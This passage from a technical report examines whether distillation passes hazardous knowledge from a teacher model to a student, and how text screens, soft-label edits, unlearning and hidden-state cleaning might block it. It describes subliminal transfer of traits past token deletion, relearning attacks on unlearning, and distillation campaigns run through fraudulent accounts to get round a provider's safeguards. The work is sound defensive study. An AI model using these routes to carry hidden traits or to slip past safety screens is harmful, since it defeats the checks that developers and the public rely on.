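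A safe quota would also have to be far lower than 30%. That threshold was high because the model had more than a million biographies to learn. By the same theory, the model would start to learn a set a thousand times smaller at a share of about 0.05%, and a hazardous method may consist of far fewer facts than that smaller set.

How often each fact appears matters more than the topic's total share. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the biographies and repeated them more often, without increasing their total share, accuracy on the full set rose from almost zero to 37%. In a related test on real biographies, adding short summaries equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. A teacher that concisely restates the same few facts in many answers could have a similar effect. A quota should therefore limit repetition as well as volume, which requires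 recognising the same fact in different words.

A quota low enough to keep the student from learning a rare laboratory method could also keep it from learning legitimate facts about a rare disease. Gu and colleagues tested biographies and simple mathematics, not hazardous subjects. Real topics mix common facts with rare ones, so the thresholds would be less sharp.

#### Removing adjacent fields

Filtering neighbouring fields out of the training data removes both scattered pieces of hazardous knowledge and material from which a model could infer it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* on 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only articles classed as biology, while a stricter one also removed those classed as medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

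The stricter filter left the model worse at predicting biology text, so it had been learning some biology from the neighbouring articles. But the filter did little to prevent relearning, since the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million after the narrower filter. The model also did worse on the neighbouring fields, where removing biology alone had already done some harm. An 8% increase in resistance is a small gain for giving up three fields of science. The result might differ for a specific hazardous method, because the researchers measured loss on biology in general.

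More precise filters have the opposite weakness. The token filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical capability with less loss of biology capability than a document filter, but the additional text it keeps also gives the student more information to combine.

Shilov and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require discarding articles on the neighbouring fields. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, and articles labelled as biology updated only that part. After training, they set its weights to zero. The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it did better on the neighbouring fields than the strictly filtered one. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% or 6%.

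This approach might help with harmless-looking samples, because unlabelled text on the target subject also tends to update the reserved part. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After the researchers removed the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would have taught it. But the models were very small and trained on ordinary text, not on a teacher's outputs. The method might also miss a general skill, which the student uses for legitimate science too.

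#### Testing a small student first

A developer could distil a small student on the screened dataset and test it before paying for the full run. The test measures the combined effect of the samples directly, and it doesn't require removing any legitimate science from the dataset. If the small student has gained hazardous knowledge, the developer has good reason not to go ahead.

A clean result from a small student is much less informative. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, small models learned almost none of the biographies in a training mixture, while larger models trained on the same mixture learned most of them. The change with size was abrupt. They warn that small models may give little or no indication of what larger ones will learn. A small student is also likely to be worse at combining what it has learned.

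The developer could partly compensate by giving the small student more of the sensitive material. With the measured exponent, a student a tenth of the final size would need to see each fact about 14 times as often. At best, this would correct for how well the student stores facts, not for the larger model's greater ability to combine them. A full-size student trained on part of the data would be a better check on that ability, though it would cost more and could miss facts that need more repetition.

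### Do soft labels make the problem worse?

Soft labels probably increase this risk, because the student can combine information from the labels as well as from the text. The closest experiment is Behrens and Zdeborová's test on GPT-2, in which students inferred many withheld labels from the teacher's probabilities on other items, though the dataset was small and artificial.

For language models distilled on screened text, the case rests on argument and is strongest for inference. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, a model had to learn from individual flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. A teacher that already knows the coin's bias assigns heads a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, so a student can learn the bias from a single soft label. Similarly, a teacher that knows a hidden fact can make the indirect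 evidence for it much clearer, even though every sample still looks harmless.

Soft labels could also supply a detail that the text leaves vague, such as a heating time. The evidence on general skill is mixed. Soft labels improved reasoning in work by He and colleagues, but in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, text passed on exam ability about as well as soft labels did.

Topic quotas don't address this problem because they count only the text, and labels on permitted subjects can still reveal information about a restricted one. Removing text on adjacent fields should help somewhat, since it removes many of the prefixes after which the teacher's labels would reveal hazardous information. Testing a student measures the combined effect of the text and the labels, provided that the developer distils the test student with the same kind of labels as the final one.

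## Can the teacher's probabilities and hidden states be cleaned before distillation?

A developer can clean soft labels by editing them or by changing the teacher that produces them. Deleting listed tokens from the labels sharply reduces the transfer of preferences, but a preference for a word can still reach the student through the probabilities of related words. Suppressing knowledge in the teacher before distillation worked well for Korean and arithmetic in small models, but less convincingly for the WMDP questions. Methods for cleaning hidden states exist, but researchers have hardly tested them on language models.

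### Editing the labels

A text screen leaves the soft labels on the kept text unchanged, so the labels need separate treatment. The simplest option is to skip them at flagged positions:

$$L_{\text{skip}} = \sum_t m_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)$$

where $m_t$ is 0 at flagged positions and 1 elsewhere. A classifier can flag a position because of the surrounding text. A rule can also flag it because the teacher gives a list of hazardous tokens, $B$, more than some small total probability. With a limit of 1%, the rule would skip the label after "The workshop seals its jars with", where quillane, the invented sealing compound, has 2%. The student could still train on the word in the text, such as "wax". Skipping discards everything the label conveys at that position, so a low limit may cost many useful labels.

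A gentler edit deletes only the listed tokens and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde p(v\mid c) = \frac{p(v\mid c)}{1-p(B\mid c)}, \qquad v \notin B$$

*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) rescales a teacher's predictions in this way to make a model forget whole classes. It explains that the result is the teacher's prediction given that the answer is one of the retained classes. In the quillane example, rescaling gives the student the same target as perfectly screened text would.

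The developer must also decide how to treat the student's probability for a deleted token. If the token stays in the student's softmax, its target is zero, and training pushes its probability down. If the training code removes the token from both models' distributions, its logit gets no direct gradient and can drift as the rest of the network changes. The two main experiments on deletion used the second method, so they don't show how well the first would work.

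Top-K truncation needs no list. Tang and colleagues give the gradient for the version that doesn't rescale the kept probabilities. If the kept tokens have a total probability of $M$, the gradient on the student's logit for token $i$ is

$$M\,q_i - p_i\,\mathbf 1[i \in S_K]$$

where the last factor is 1 for kept tokens and 0 for others. The loss is lowest when each kept token has probability $p_i/M$ and every other token has zero. Truncation therefore suppresses a hazardous word outside the top K and amplifies one inside it. If ten kept tokens hold 60% of the probability and the hazardous word has 1%, the student's target for that word is 1.7%.

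### Deleting a preference for bears

Most evidence on editing soft labels comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it. In the best-known experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who named the effect, a teacher with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them developed the same preference. The traits in this research are mostly preferences and other dispositions, not facts.

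Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love bears. On prompts about a favourite animal, the fine-tuned model's probability for "bear" rose from 0.1% to 27.6%. The students were copies of the original model, and they acquired the preference even though they trained on their own screened text.

In the top-K experiments, which used forward KL, keeping 5 to 30 tokens per position transferred more of the preference than keeping all 50,304. One likely reason is that the kept tokens were amplified. After fine-tuning, bear-related tokens also appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as before. When only one token was kept, students the same size as the teacher predicted ordinary text so poorly that the researchers excluded them.

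Truncation is therefore a poor defence against anything to which the teacher assigns a fairly high probability, and it can make students worse at predicting text. In one pair of models, the control students' perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose to 1.7 times its starting value when they trained on all tokens and to 3.1 times at a K of 1. Truncation may still block information carried by very small probabilities, as Behrens and Zdeborová suspected from their work on memorised labels.

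Deleting tokens worked much better. The researchers listed 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, removed them from both models' distributions and kept the top ten remaining tokens. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the level of the control students. When the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was the larger Pythia-410M, deletion prevented almost all of the transfer. Most developers distil into a model of a different size, so this result may be closer to practice.

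The list also left out related words such as "grizzly", and it missed "Bears" at the start of a line, which takes two tokens and so stayed in the loss. Tang and colleagues can't rule out that such tokens carried the remaining preference.

Changing the training text made little difference. Students trained on ordinary web and reference text with the teacher's labels acquired about as much of the preference as students trained on their own writing. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. So a developer can't expect to solve the problem by using fewer documents or documents from a different writer.

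### A word that was never a training target

Even deleting every spelling of a word from the teacher's probabilities may not stop a student from learning to favour it. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned teachers to favour one token, such as "seven" or "owl". Students then trained on the teachers' soft labels for random text, with that token removed from both the teacher's and the student's distributions. Although the token was never a training target, its probability on neutral prompts rose from about 0.007% to about 50% in Pythia-410M and 60% in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

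The explanation is in the output matrix. A token's logit is the product of its row in that matrix and the hidden state, and related tokens have similar rows. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "six", "eight" and "nine". To match those probabilities, the student shifts its hidden state by some amount $\Delta h$, which also changes the logit of the deleted token $\tau$:

$$\Delta z_\tau = w_\tau \cdot \Delta h$$

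Suppose that all rows of the student's output matrix have length 1, and the student raises the logit of "eight" by 3 by moving the hidden state along that token's row. If the row for "seven" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the row for "eight", the logit of "seven" rises by 2.4. That multiplies the odds of "seven" against an unaffected word by about 11, although no label included "seven".

Madl tested this by also deleting the tokens whose rows were most similar to the favoured one's.

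| Other tokens deleted | Student's probability for the favoured token |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 5 most similar | 33% |
| 20 most similar | 21% |
| 100 most similar | 3% |
| 100 random tokens of similar frequency | 49% |

These figures come from a single run, but the pattern is clear. Truncation again didn't help. Students trained only on the teacher's most probable remaining token at each position gave the favoured token a probability of 51%, compared with 55% for students trained on soft labels. The effect was smaller on natural text, where distillation raised the token's probability by 15 percentage points rather than 49.

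Editing the finished student is a more precise repair. Madl changed the favoured token's row so that it no longer overlapped with the rows of similar tokens. The token's probability fell below 0.1%, and the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. But this works only for a trait tied to a particular word. In another experiment, the teachers had learned to agree with false statements, and their students still acquired about 63% of the effect when trained with the words of agreement and correction deleted. Deleting similar tokens didn't stop that transfer.

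### Would deletion work better on facts?

Cleaning the teacher's probabilities might work better on a hazardous name such as "quillane". Madl's teachers favoured their token almost everywhere, so the labels kept pushing the student's hidden state in the same direction. A teacher that knows about quillane raises the word's probability only after certain prefixes. Madl's students had also already learned that "seven" belongs with "eight". A student pretrained on filtered data has had little chance to learn which words "quillane" resembles, so that word's row in the output matrix may not overlap much with the rows of related words.

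Deletion is much less suitable for the recipe, which consists mostly of ordinary tokens. Skipping works better there because a classifier can detect from the prefix that the text is about making quillane and drop the whole label. It would be sensible to combine the two by deleting hazardous names everywhere and skipping all labels inside hazardous passages, but this would still miss harmless-looking prefixes that lead up to a quantity.

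All of these edits require the developer to know what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* tries to avoid this by fine-tuning copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher. It looks for a direction that all the resulting weight changes share, by dividing their average in each direction by how much they vary there:

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how the changes differ between datasets. Removing the direction $\hat u$ suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of task performance. But the method assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. This is true of liking owls, which doesn't help a model write code. Hazardous biology, however, overlaps with knowledge that helps a model answer ordinary biology questions, so the method would probably have trouble separating the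 two.

### Suppressing the knowledge in the teacher

A developer can apply unlearning to the teacher and then distil from the altered model, which avoids editing labels one by one. Lee and colleagues tested this in the Korean and arithmetic experiments described earlier.

The model that had to forget Korean had 100 million parameters and trained on two billion tokens. The one that had to forget multiplication and division had 300 million parameters and trained on equations and word problems mixed with English text. The researchers tried three unlearning methods:

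| Method | On the unwanted material | On the material to keep |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the ordinary next-token loss | Lowers the same loss |
| MaxEnt | Pushes the predicted probabilities toward being equal | Lowers the ordinary loss |
| RMU | Pushes activations at chosen layers toward a random direction | Keeps activations close to the original |

MaxEnt worked best on arithmetic. Accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. On Korean, MaxEnt raised the model's loss from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions on Korean text had become almost useless.

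The researchers then used forward KL to distill each suppressed teacher into a randomly initialised student of the same size. They did not screen the text, which was the same kind of data the original model was trained on. Half of it was Korean in one experiment, and it included multiplication and division in the other. The student saw a great deal of text from the unwanted domain, but the soft labels on that text came from a teacher that no longer expressed the skill, and training on those labels did not restore the skill.

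This depends on training only on the soft labels. Many developers blend them with the ordinary next-token loss, which would have taught the student Korean directly from the text. A developer who relies on a suppressed teacher should turn off the ordinary loss wherever hazardous text might remain.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the skills were really missing by having the models relearn them from about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. The distilled students relearned the skill more slowly than the suppressed teachers did, with all three methods and in both domains. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained without the unwanted material.

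#### Why the student must start fresh

As described earlier, a model that has an unwanted skill can learn to match the outputs of a model that never had it, yet recover the skill quickly. The same researchers also distilled the model without the skill into a student that started from random weights. This student matched the outputs just as closely, but it learned the skill about as slowly as its teacher.

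The soft labels were the same, so the difference must come from the starting weights. Training changes weights only as much as it takes to match the new outputs, and a model that already has a skill can match them by suppressing the skill without removing it. A model that starts from random weights has no skill to suppress, and a student pretrained on filtered data should similarly have little hazardous knowledge to suppress. This doesn't apply to a student made by cutting layers out of the unfiltered teacher, because it inherits some of the teacher's weights.

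Some unlearning methods lack this advantage because they distil back into the original model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) adjusts a model's logits using two auxiliary models, then trains the original model to match the adjusted output on the unwanted material. This avoids running three models at once, but the original model's weights may still contain the knowledge that the adjustment hid. The adjusted logits could instead serve as soft labels for a fresh student.

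#### Partial resets

Training a student from random weights is expensive if the goal is only to repair an existing model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha$ at 0 the weights are unchanged, and with both settings at 1 the model is completely random. Distillation continues until the damaged model regains at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the wanted material, or has made one pass through the data.

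More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Needing fewer labels may matter more than using less computation, since a filter has to classify the whole corpus.

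#### Weaker results on arithmetic and WMDP

The teacher has to lose the unwanted skill without losing too much else. RMU left its arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, but only 62% on addition and subtraction. The student distilled from this teacher relearned the unwanted skill faster than the students of the other two teachers, though more slowly than the RMU teacher did. A skill that the teacher still partly expresses can pass to the student through the teacher's soft labels.

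Stronger unlearning in the teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *DUET* (2026) distilled from a teacher that had been through aggressive gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted material without limit. The student didn't forget that material properly and lost much of its general knowledge. Using the teacher's labels only on the unwanted material helped, but the student still did worse than one trained with the paper's own method, which uses a prompt to change the teacher's answers.

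The WMDP results are the most relevant to hazardous knowledge, but they are weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and were limited to distilling on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used in its original training. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning biology and cybersecurity, but its score on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, fell by about five points. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general performance.

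The researchers could damage the weights only mildly because the model couldn't recover from heavier damage. At an $\alpha$ of 0.25, which the main tests used, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%. It was 37% at 0.35 and 25%, the level of random guessing, at 0.6. The researchers expect a large developer to do better with more computation and the original training data, which is plausible but untested. The distillation text was mostly general web pages, encyclopedia articles and chat data. Unlike in the Korean experiment, the researchers didn't deliberately include large amounts of text from the unwanted domain.

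### What unlearning leaves on harmless text

Unlearning targets hazardous text, but soft labels can also reveal hazardous knowledge after harmless prefixes. The part of the loss that protects useful knowledge may preserve this leak. In the WMDP experiments, MaxEnt kept the teacher's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. If the original model gives "quillane" a 2% probability after "The workshop seals its jars with", and the developer treats that sentence as harmless, this part of the loss trains the teacher to keep the probability near 2%.

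The Korean experiment was unlikely to reveal such a problem, because English text is seldom followed by a Korean word. Hazardous and ordinary chemistry are much more alike. A developer could check for the problem by running the original and suppressed teachers on harmless text and comparing the probabilities they give the listed tokens. If the suppressed teacher still gives those tokens too much probability, the developer can delete them from its soft labels.

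Testing the teacher's answers is not enough to tell how much it will pass on to a student. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with similar preferences can pass them on to very different degrees. When the sentences about bears came at the start of each training document instead of the end, the teacher's preference for bears was about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it. Two suppressed teachers with the same score on a hazard test might likewise leak different amounts of hazardous knowledge through their soft labels.

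### Cleaning hidden states

Hidden-state distillation has no token probabilities to delete, so the developer has to change the activation vectors that the student matches. One option is to use a teacher that has been through RMU. On hazardous text $x_f$ and harmless text $x_r$, its loss is roughly

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets its length and $h_0$ is the original model's activation. If the first term reached zero, every hazardous prefix would give the student the same meaningless vector to match. On harmless prefixes the second term keeps the original activations, including anything they represent about quillane.

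RMU may also leave usable information in the teacher's activations on hazardous text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that RMU was more resistant to relearning on WMDP biology and cybersecurity with an added term that targets the minor components of the activations. This suggests that ordinary RMU changes the largest components and leaves some knowledge in the smaller ones, which a student could learn to match. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, RMU acted directly on layers 5 to 11, so a student that matched an earlier layer might also receive activations that had changed very little.

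Another option is linear concept erasure, which finds the direction that represents a concept and removes that component from every activation. For a direction $w$, the cleaned matching loss is

$$\sum_t \big\lVert W h_S(c_t) - P\,h_T(c_t)\big\rVert^2, \qquad P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

In the earlier Canberra example, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the output rows are (2, 0) for Canberra, (1, 1) for Sydney and (0, 0) for "purple". Removing the Canberra direction changes the hidden state to (0, 1). Canberra's logit falls from 4 to 0, so it becomes no more likely than "purple". Sydney's logit also falls, from 3 to 1, because its row overlaps with Canberra's. Removing a hazardous concept could damage information about related science in the same way.

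In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of matching on image classifiers. They removed the direction for one class from the teacher's features and trained a student to match the result on images of that class. In a fully trained classifier, the directions for different classes tend to be evenly spaced, and the researchers proved that removing one leaves the others evenly spaced. The method outperformed earlier ones on two sets of everyday images and one of tissue samples, measured by both the model's answers and its internal features. However, the student started as a copy of the original network, and concepts in a language model are not evenly spaced in this way.

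The closest test on language models involved a teacher's preference for an animal, which passed to students through text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* measured the average difference in the teacher's activations with and without a prompt telling it to like the animal. Removing that direction from the activations while the teacher wrote number sequences prevented nearly all of the transfer. A preference may be simple enough to lie mostly in one direction, but a laboratory procedure involves many facts that probably don't share a single direction. The experiment also didn't train students to match the teacher's activations.

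Erasing a direction from activations removes only the information a linear formula could read along that direction. The student is a nonlinear network, so it might recover the rest. If the developer cleans only the stored activations, the teacher's soft labels remain unchanged and need separate treatment. Until someone tests a cleaned activation target on facts the student can't learn elsewhere, it is safer to leave out hidden-state matching. A developer who wants a richer signal than text can use edited soft labels, which are at least probabilities of known tokens.

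## What do developers screen when they distil their own models?

Developers often report filtering training text for safety, but they publish almost nothing about screening a teacher's probabilities. Of the developers covered here, only OpenAI reports using a filter aimed at weapons knowledge. It used the filter for its gpt-oss models, but it doesn't name a teacher for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published record whether distillation has restored anything that such a filter removed.

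### Which modes are in use

Google DeepMind documents its use of soft labels best, in its Gemma family of open models. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss as the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation in the pretraining of every model in the family, using 256 tokens per position. The software draws those tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If the teacher gives quillane, the invented sealing compound, a 2% probability, at least one of 256 independent draws will select it more than 99% of the time. A word at 0.1% would appear in 23% of the labels. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes a similar shortened soft label for the smaller models in that series.

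Gemma 4, the newest Gemma, is harder to classify. It learned from teacher text, since Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, states that Gemini 3 models wrote some of the training data. It may also have learned from soft labels, because Google DeepMind describes its pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, though without mentioning distillation.

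DeepSeek trained its R1 students on text that R1 generated. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 had a round of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, but DeepSeek documents no such training for the students. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B without reinforcement learning, first on data prepared in advance with a larger Qwen3 model, and then on the larger model's scores for text that Qwen3-8B generated.

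Reflection trained two experts as teachers for its model Beam, one for coding and reasoning and the other for safety and conversation, both from Beam's own base model. It fine-tuned the student on text from both experts and finished with on-policy distillation, using reverse KL over the full vocabulary. The reasoning expert scored all the science prompts, and the safety expert scored all the safety prompts.

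| Model | Teacher | What the teacher supplied | Filter on the teacher's own data | Screen on the student's text | Screen on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Unnamed | Soft labels | Undisclosed | Unsafe and sensitive content | None mentioned |
| Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 models, possibly others | Text; soft labels undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unsafe and sensitive content | Undisclosed |
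| DeepSeek-R1 students | DeepSeek-R1 | Text | Unclear | Unclear | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Text, then on-policy scores | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beam, midtraining | Several open models | Text | Undisclosed | Correctness and quality | Not applicable |
| Beam, post-training | Two experts from Beam's own base | Text, then on-policy scores | Sexual content and personal data | Safety examples, for wrong compliance or refusal | None mentioned |
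| gpt-oss | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Weapons knowledge, in pretraining data | Undisclosed |

The DeepSeek and Qwen rows rest on a secondary account, so "unclear" doesn't mean that the developers' own reports are silent.

### Filtering first, distilling later

**Gemma 3** has the same setup as the quillane example. Google filtered the pretraining text and trained the student on soft labels for what remained. It then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and judged their knowledge to be low. This is mildly reassuring, but Google tested no control student and doesn't describe its filter as covering weapons knowledge. The models may also have been too weak to score well, so the result may not hold for Gemma 4, whose largest model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3's largest.

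**gpt-oss** has the most relevant filter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. O'Brien and colleagues point out in a blog post that developers who report such filtering, including OpenAI, don't describe their methods, how much data they removed or what effect it had.

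After pretraining, OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, which begins with worked examples of reasoning about safety rules. The model card doesn't identify the model that wrote those examples. If that model was trained on unfiltered data, its text could have carried some of the knowledge removed from gpt-oss's pretraining data. Applying the same GPT-4o filters to its training data would have left it with little of that knowledge to pass on. Sharing one filter across a family of models is therefore a sensible way to protect later distillation, though OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it does this.

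OpenAI also tested the finished model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology. The fine-tuned version still didn't reach the company's threshold for high capability. A test like this covers knowledge from every source, including any undisclosed teacher, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, it can't show how much the filter contributed to the result.

**Beam**'s pipeline has many points where hazardous knowledge could enter. Reflection removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus but deferred filters for individual harms to future models, so distillation had no weapons filter to undo. The pipeline still shows where a leak would probably occur if Reflection added such a filter.

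The on-policy stage looks fairly safe because both experts were trained from the same base model as the student. They could hardly teach the student the contents of a document that none of them had seen, unless they learned those contents during their own additional training. The midtraining stage, between pretraining and post-training, is more exposed because open models from other developers rewrote scientific papers and textbooks as tasks and tutorials. Reflection values this rewriting because it brings out intermediate steps that papers tend to skip. In a hazardous field, those steps could be exactly what a reader of the paper lacked. The checks that *Beam Model Technical Report* describes for this text concern correctness and quality, so a future weapons filter would need to cover the rewritten text as well as the original corpus.

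Reflection did screen the safety examples. A model with the company's policy in its prompt wrote several reasoning traces for each request, and a judge discarded traces that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining traces as general reasoning about safety. A trace that sets out a dangerous method and then refuses could pass the judge's check, though the rewriting might remove the details.

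Screening the student's text during the on-policy stage would have revealed little about the teacher's influence. The student could write only words from the most probable 99% of its distribution, but the loss compared the two models' probabilities for every word. Reflection kept the teacher's full distribution because truncating it would have changed what the student was learning to match.

### Full access and text-only access

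A developer that owns the teacher can use any mode of distillation. It can also check the teacher's training data, apply unlearning to the teacher or edit its output probabilities. But an internal pipeline may bypass the safety classifiers that apply when customers use a commercial model.

An outside distiller usually gets only text, and that text has already passed whatever safeguards the provider applies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic is the alleged victim, and outsiders can't check the metadata and other evidence it cites.

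The alleged campaigns collected more than answers. Anthropic describes prompts that asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished response, which would give the student reasoning traces. Other prompts asked Claude to grade responses against a rubric. These grades are a crude substitute for on-policy scoring, since an outsider gets one grade per response instead of probabilities for every token.

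Sixteen million exchanges may also be enough text to pass on rare habits that only soft labels would convey in a smaller training set.

Anthropic lists reasoning, coding, tool use and similar skills as the targets, not weapons knowledge. The more likely risk from such data is that it improves the student model's general skill, which Kaunismaa and colleagues found harmless outputs can do. Anthropic also argues that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It does not say whether the companies screened the data they collected.

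The provider can look for patterns across accounts. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking for expert data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts suggest distillation. A provider that detects distillation this way still doesn't know which hazardous facts, if any, the student has learned.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* falls between the two kinds of access. The customer supplies prompts, and Google trains a Gemini 2.5 Flash student on the responses, reasoning and probabilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The customer gets the finished student and ten intermediate checkpoints, and can screen the prompts and test the student. The probabilities aren't among the listed outputs, so the customer probably has to rely on Google to screen them.

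### What the main options cost

#### Storing soft labels

*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) counts six bytes for each token kept in a shortened soft label, four for its identity and two for its value. A developer who has the teacher's output matrix can instead store the final hidden state, at two bytes per number, and rebuild the full distribution exactly. The table applies these figures to a training set of 10 million 500-token responses and to one of 14 trillion tokens, as many as Gemma 3's largest model trained on.

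| Stored for each position | Bytes | 5 billion tokens | 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 | 20 gigabytes | 56 terabytes |
| 15 probabilities | 90 | 450 gigabytes | 1.3 petabytes |
| 256 probabilities | 1,536 | 7.7 terabytes | 21.5 petabytes |
| Hidden state of 4,096 numbers | 8,192 | 41 terabytes | 115 petabytes |
| All 262,000 probabilities | 524,000 | 2.6 petabytes | 7.3 exabytes |

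At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 256 probabilities per position would cost about $150 a month for the smaller set and $430,000 for the larger. A developer can avoid storage by running the teacher during training, but must then pay to run it again in every new training run. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that stored labels remove the teacher from the training loop. On-policy distillation can't reuse stored labels because the student keeps writing new text.

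Deleting listed tokens from the labels takes almost no extra computation, only a lookup for each stored entry. With hidden states, the developer first has to rebuild the probabilities, which takes 0.6 to 2.1 billion operations per token for the teachers in that comparison. Reflection already rebuilds them for Beam, because it sends hidden states between machines to save bandwidth, so it could delete the listed tokens at that point.

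#### Screening every sample

A model needs roughly two operations per active weight to read or write a token, and about six to train on one. If a teacher with 22 billion active weights writes text for a student with 8 billion, writing and training together take about 92 billion operations per token. The table shows how much computation each screen would add.

| Screen | Added computation |
|---|---|
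| Classifier with 0.4 billion weights | 0.9% |
| Classifier with 3 billion weights | 6.5% |
| General model with 72 billion weights | 157% |
| Smallest classifier on everything, largest model on the 10% it flags | 17% |

These figures cover reading only, so a screen that also writes out its analysis costs more. Running a small screen first makes a strong one affordable, and a keyword search like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would be cheaper still, because it runs on ordinary processors. Human review is a bigger problem, because checking the 100,000 harmless samples wrongly flagged in the earlier example would take about 1,670 hours at one minute each.

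On-policy training requires screening the student's text as fast as the student generates it. Tang and colleagues did this in a small research run, checking each continuation before computing the loss. Beam's student wrote 4,096 responses per step, each up to 256,000 tokens long, so a comparable screen would delay training unless a large share of the hardware were reserved for it.

#### Changing the teacher

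Filtering a teacher's data takes a small share of the computation if the developer does it before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The share should be even smaller for larger models, since the computation needed to classify a document doesn't depend on the size of the model that will train on it.

Training a second, filtered teacher after the first is finished costs far more. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 newer GPUs for almost four weeks, or about 4 million GPU-hours, and its main reinforcement learning run took another 7 million. Few developers would repeat that training for a safer teacher unless they planned to distil many students from it.

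Unlearning is a cheaper way to change an existing teacher, because the developer already planned to pay for distillation. The main drawback is likely to be lower quality. If unlearning reduces the teacher's general ability, as it did in some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, every student would inherit some of that loss.
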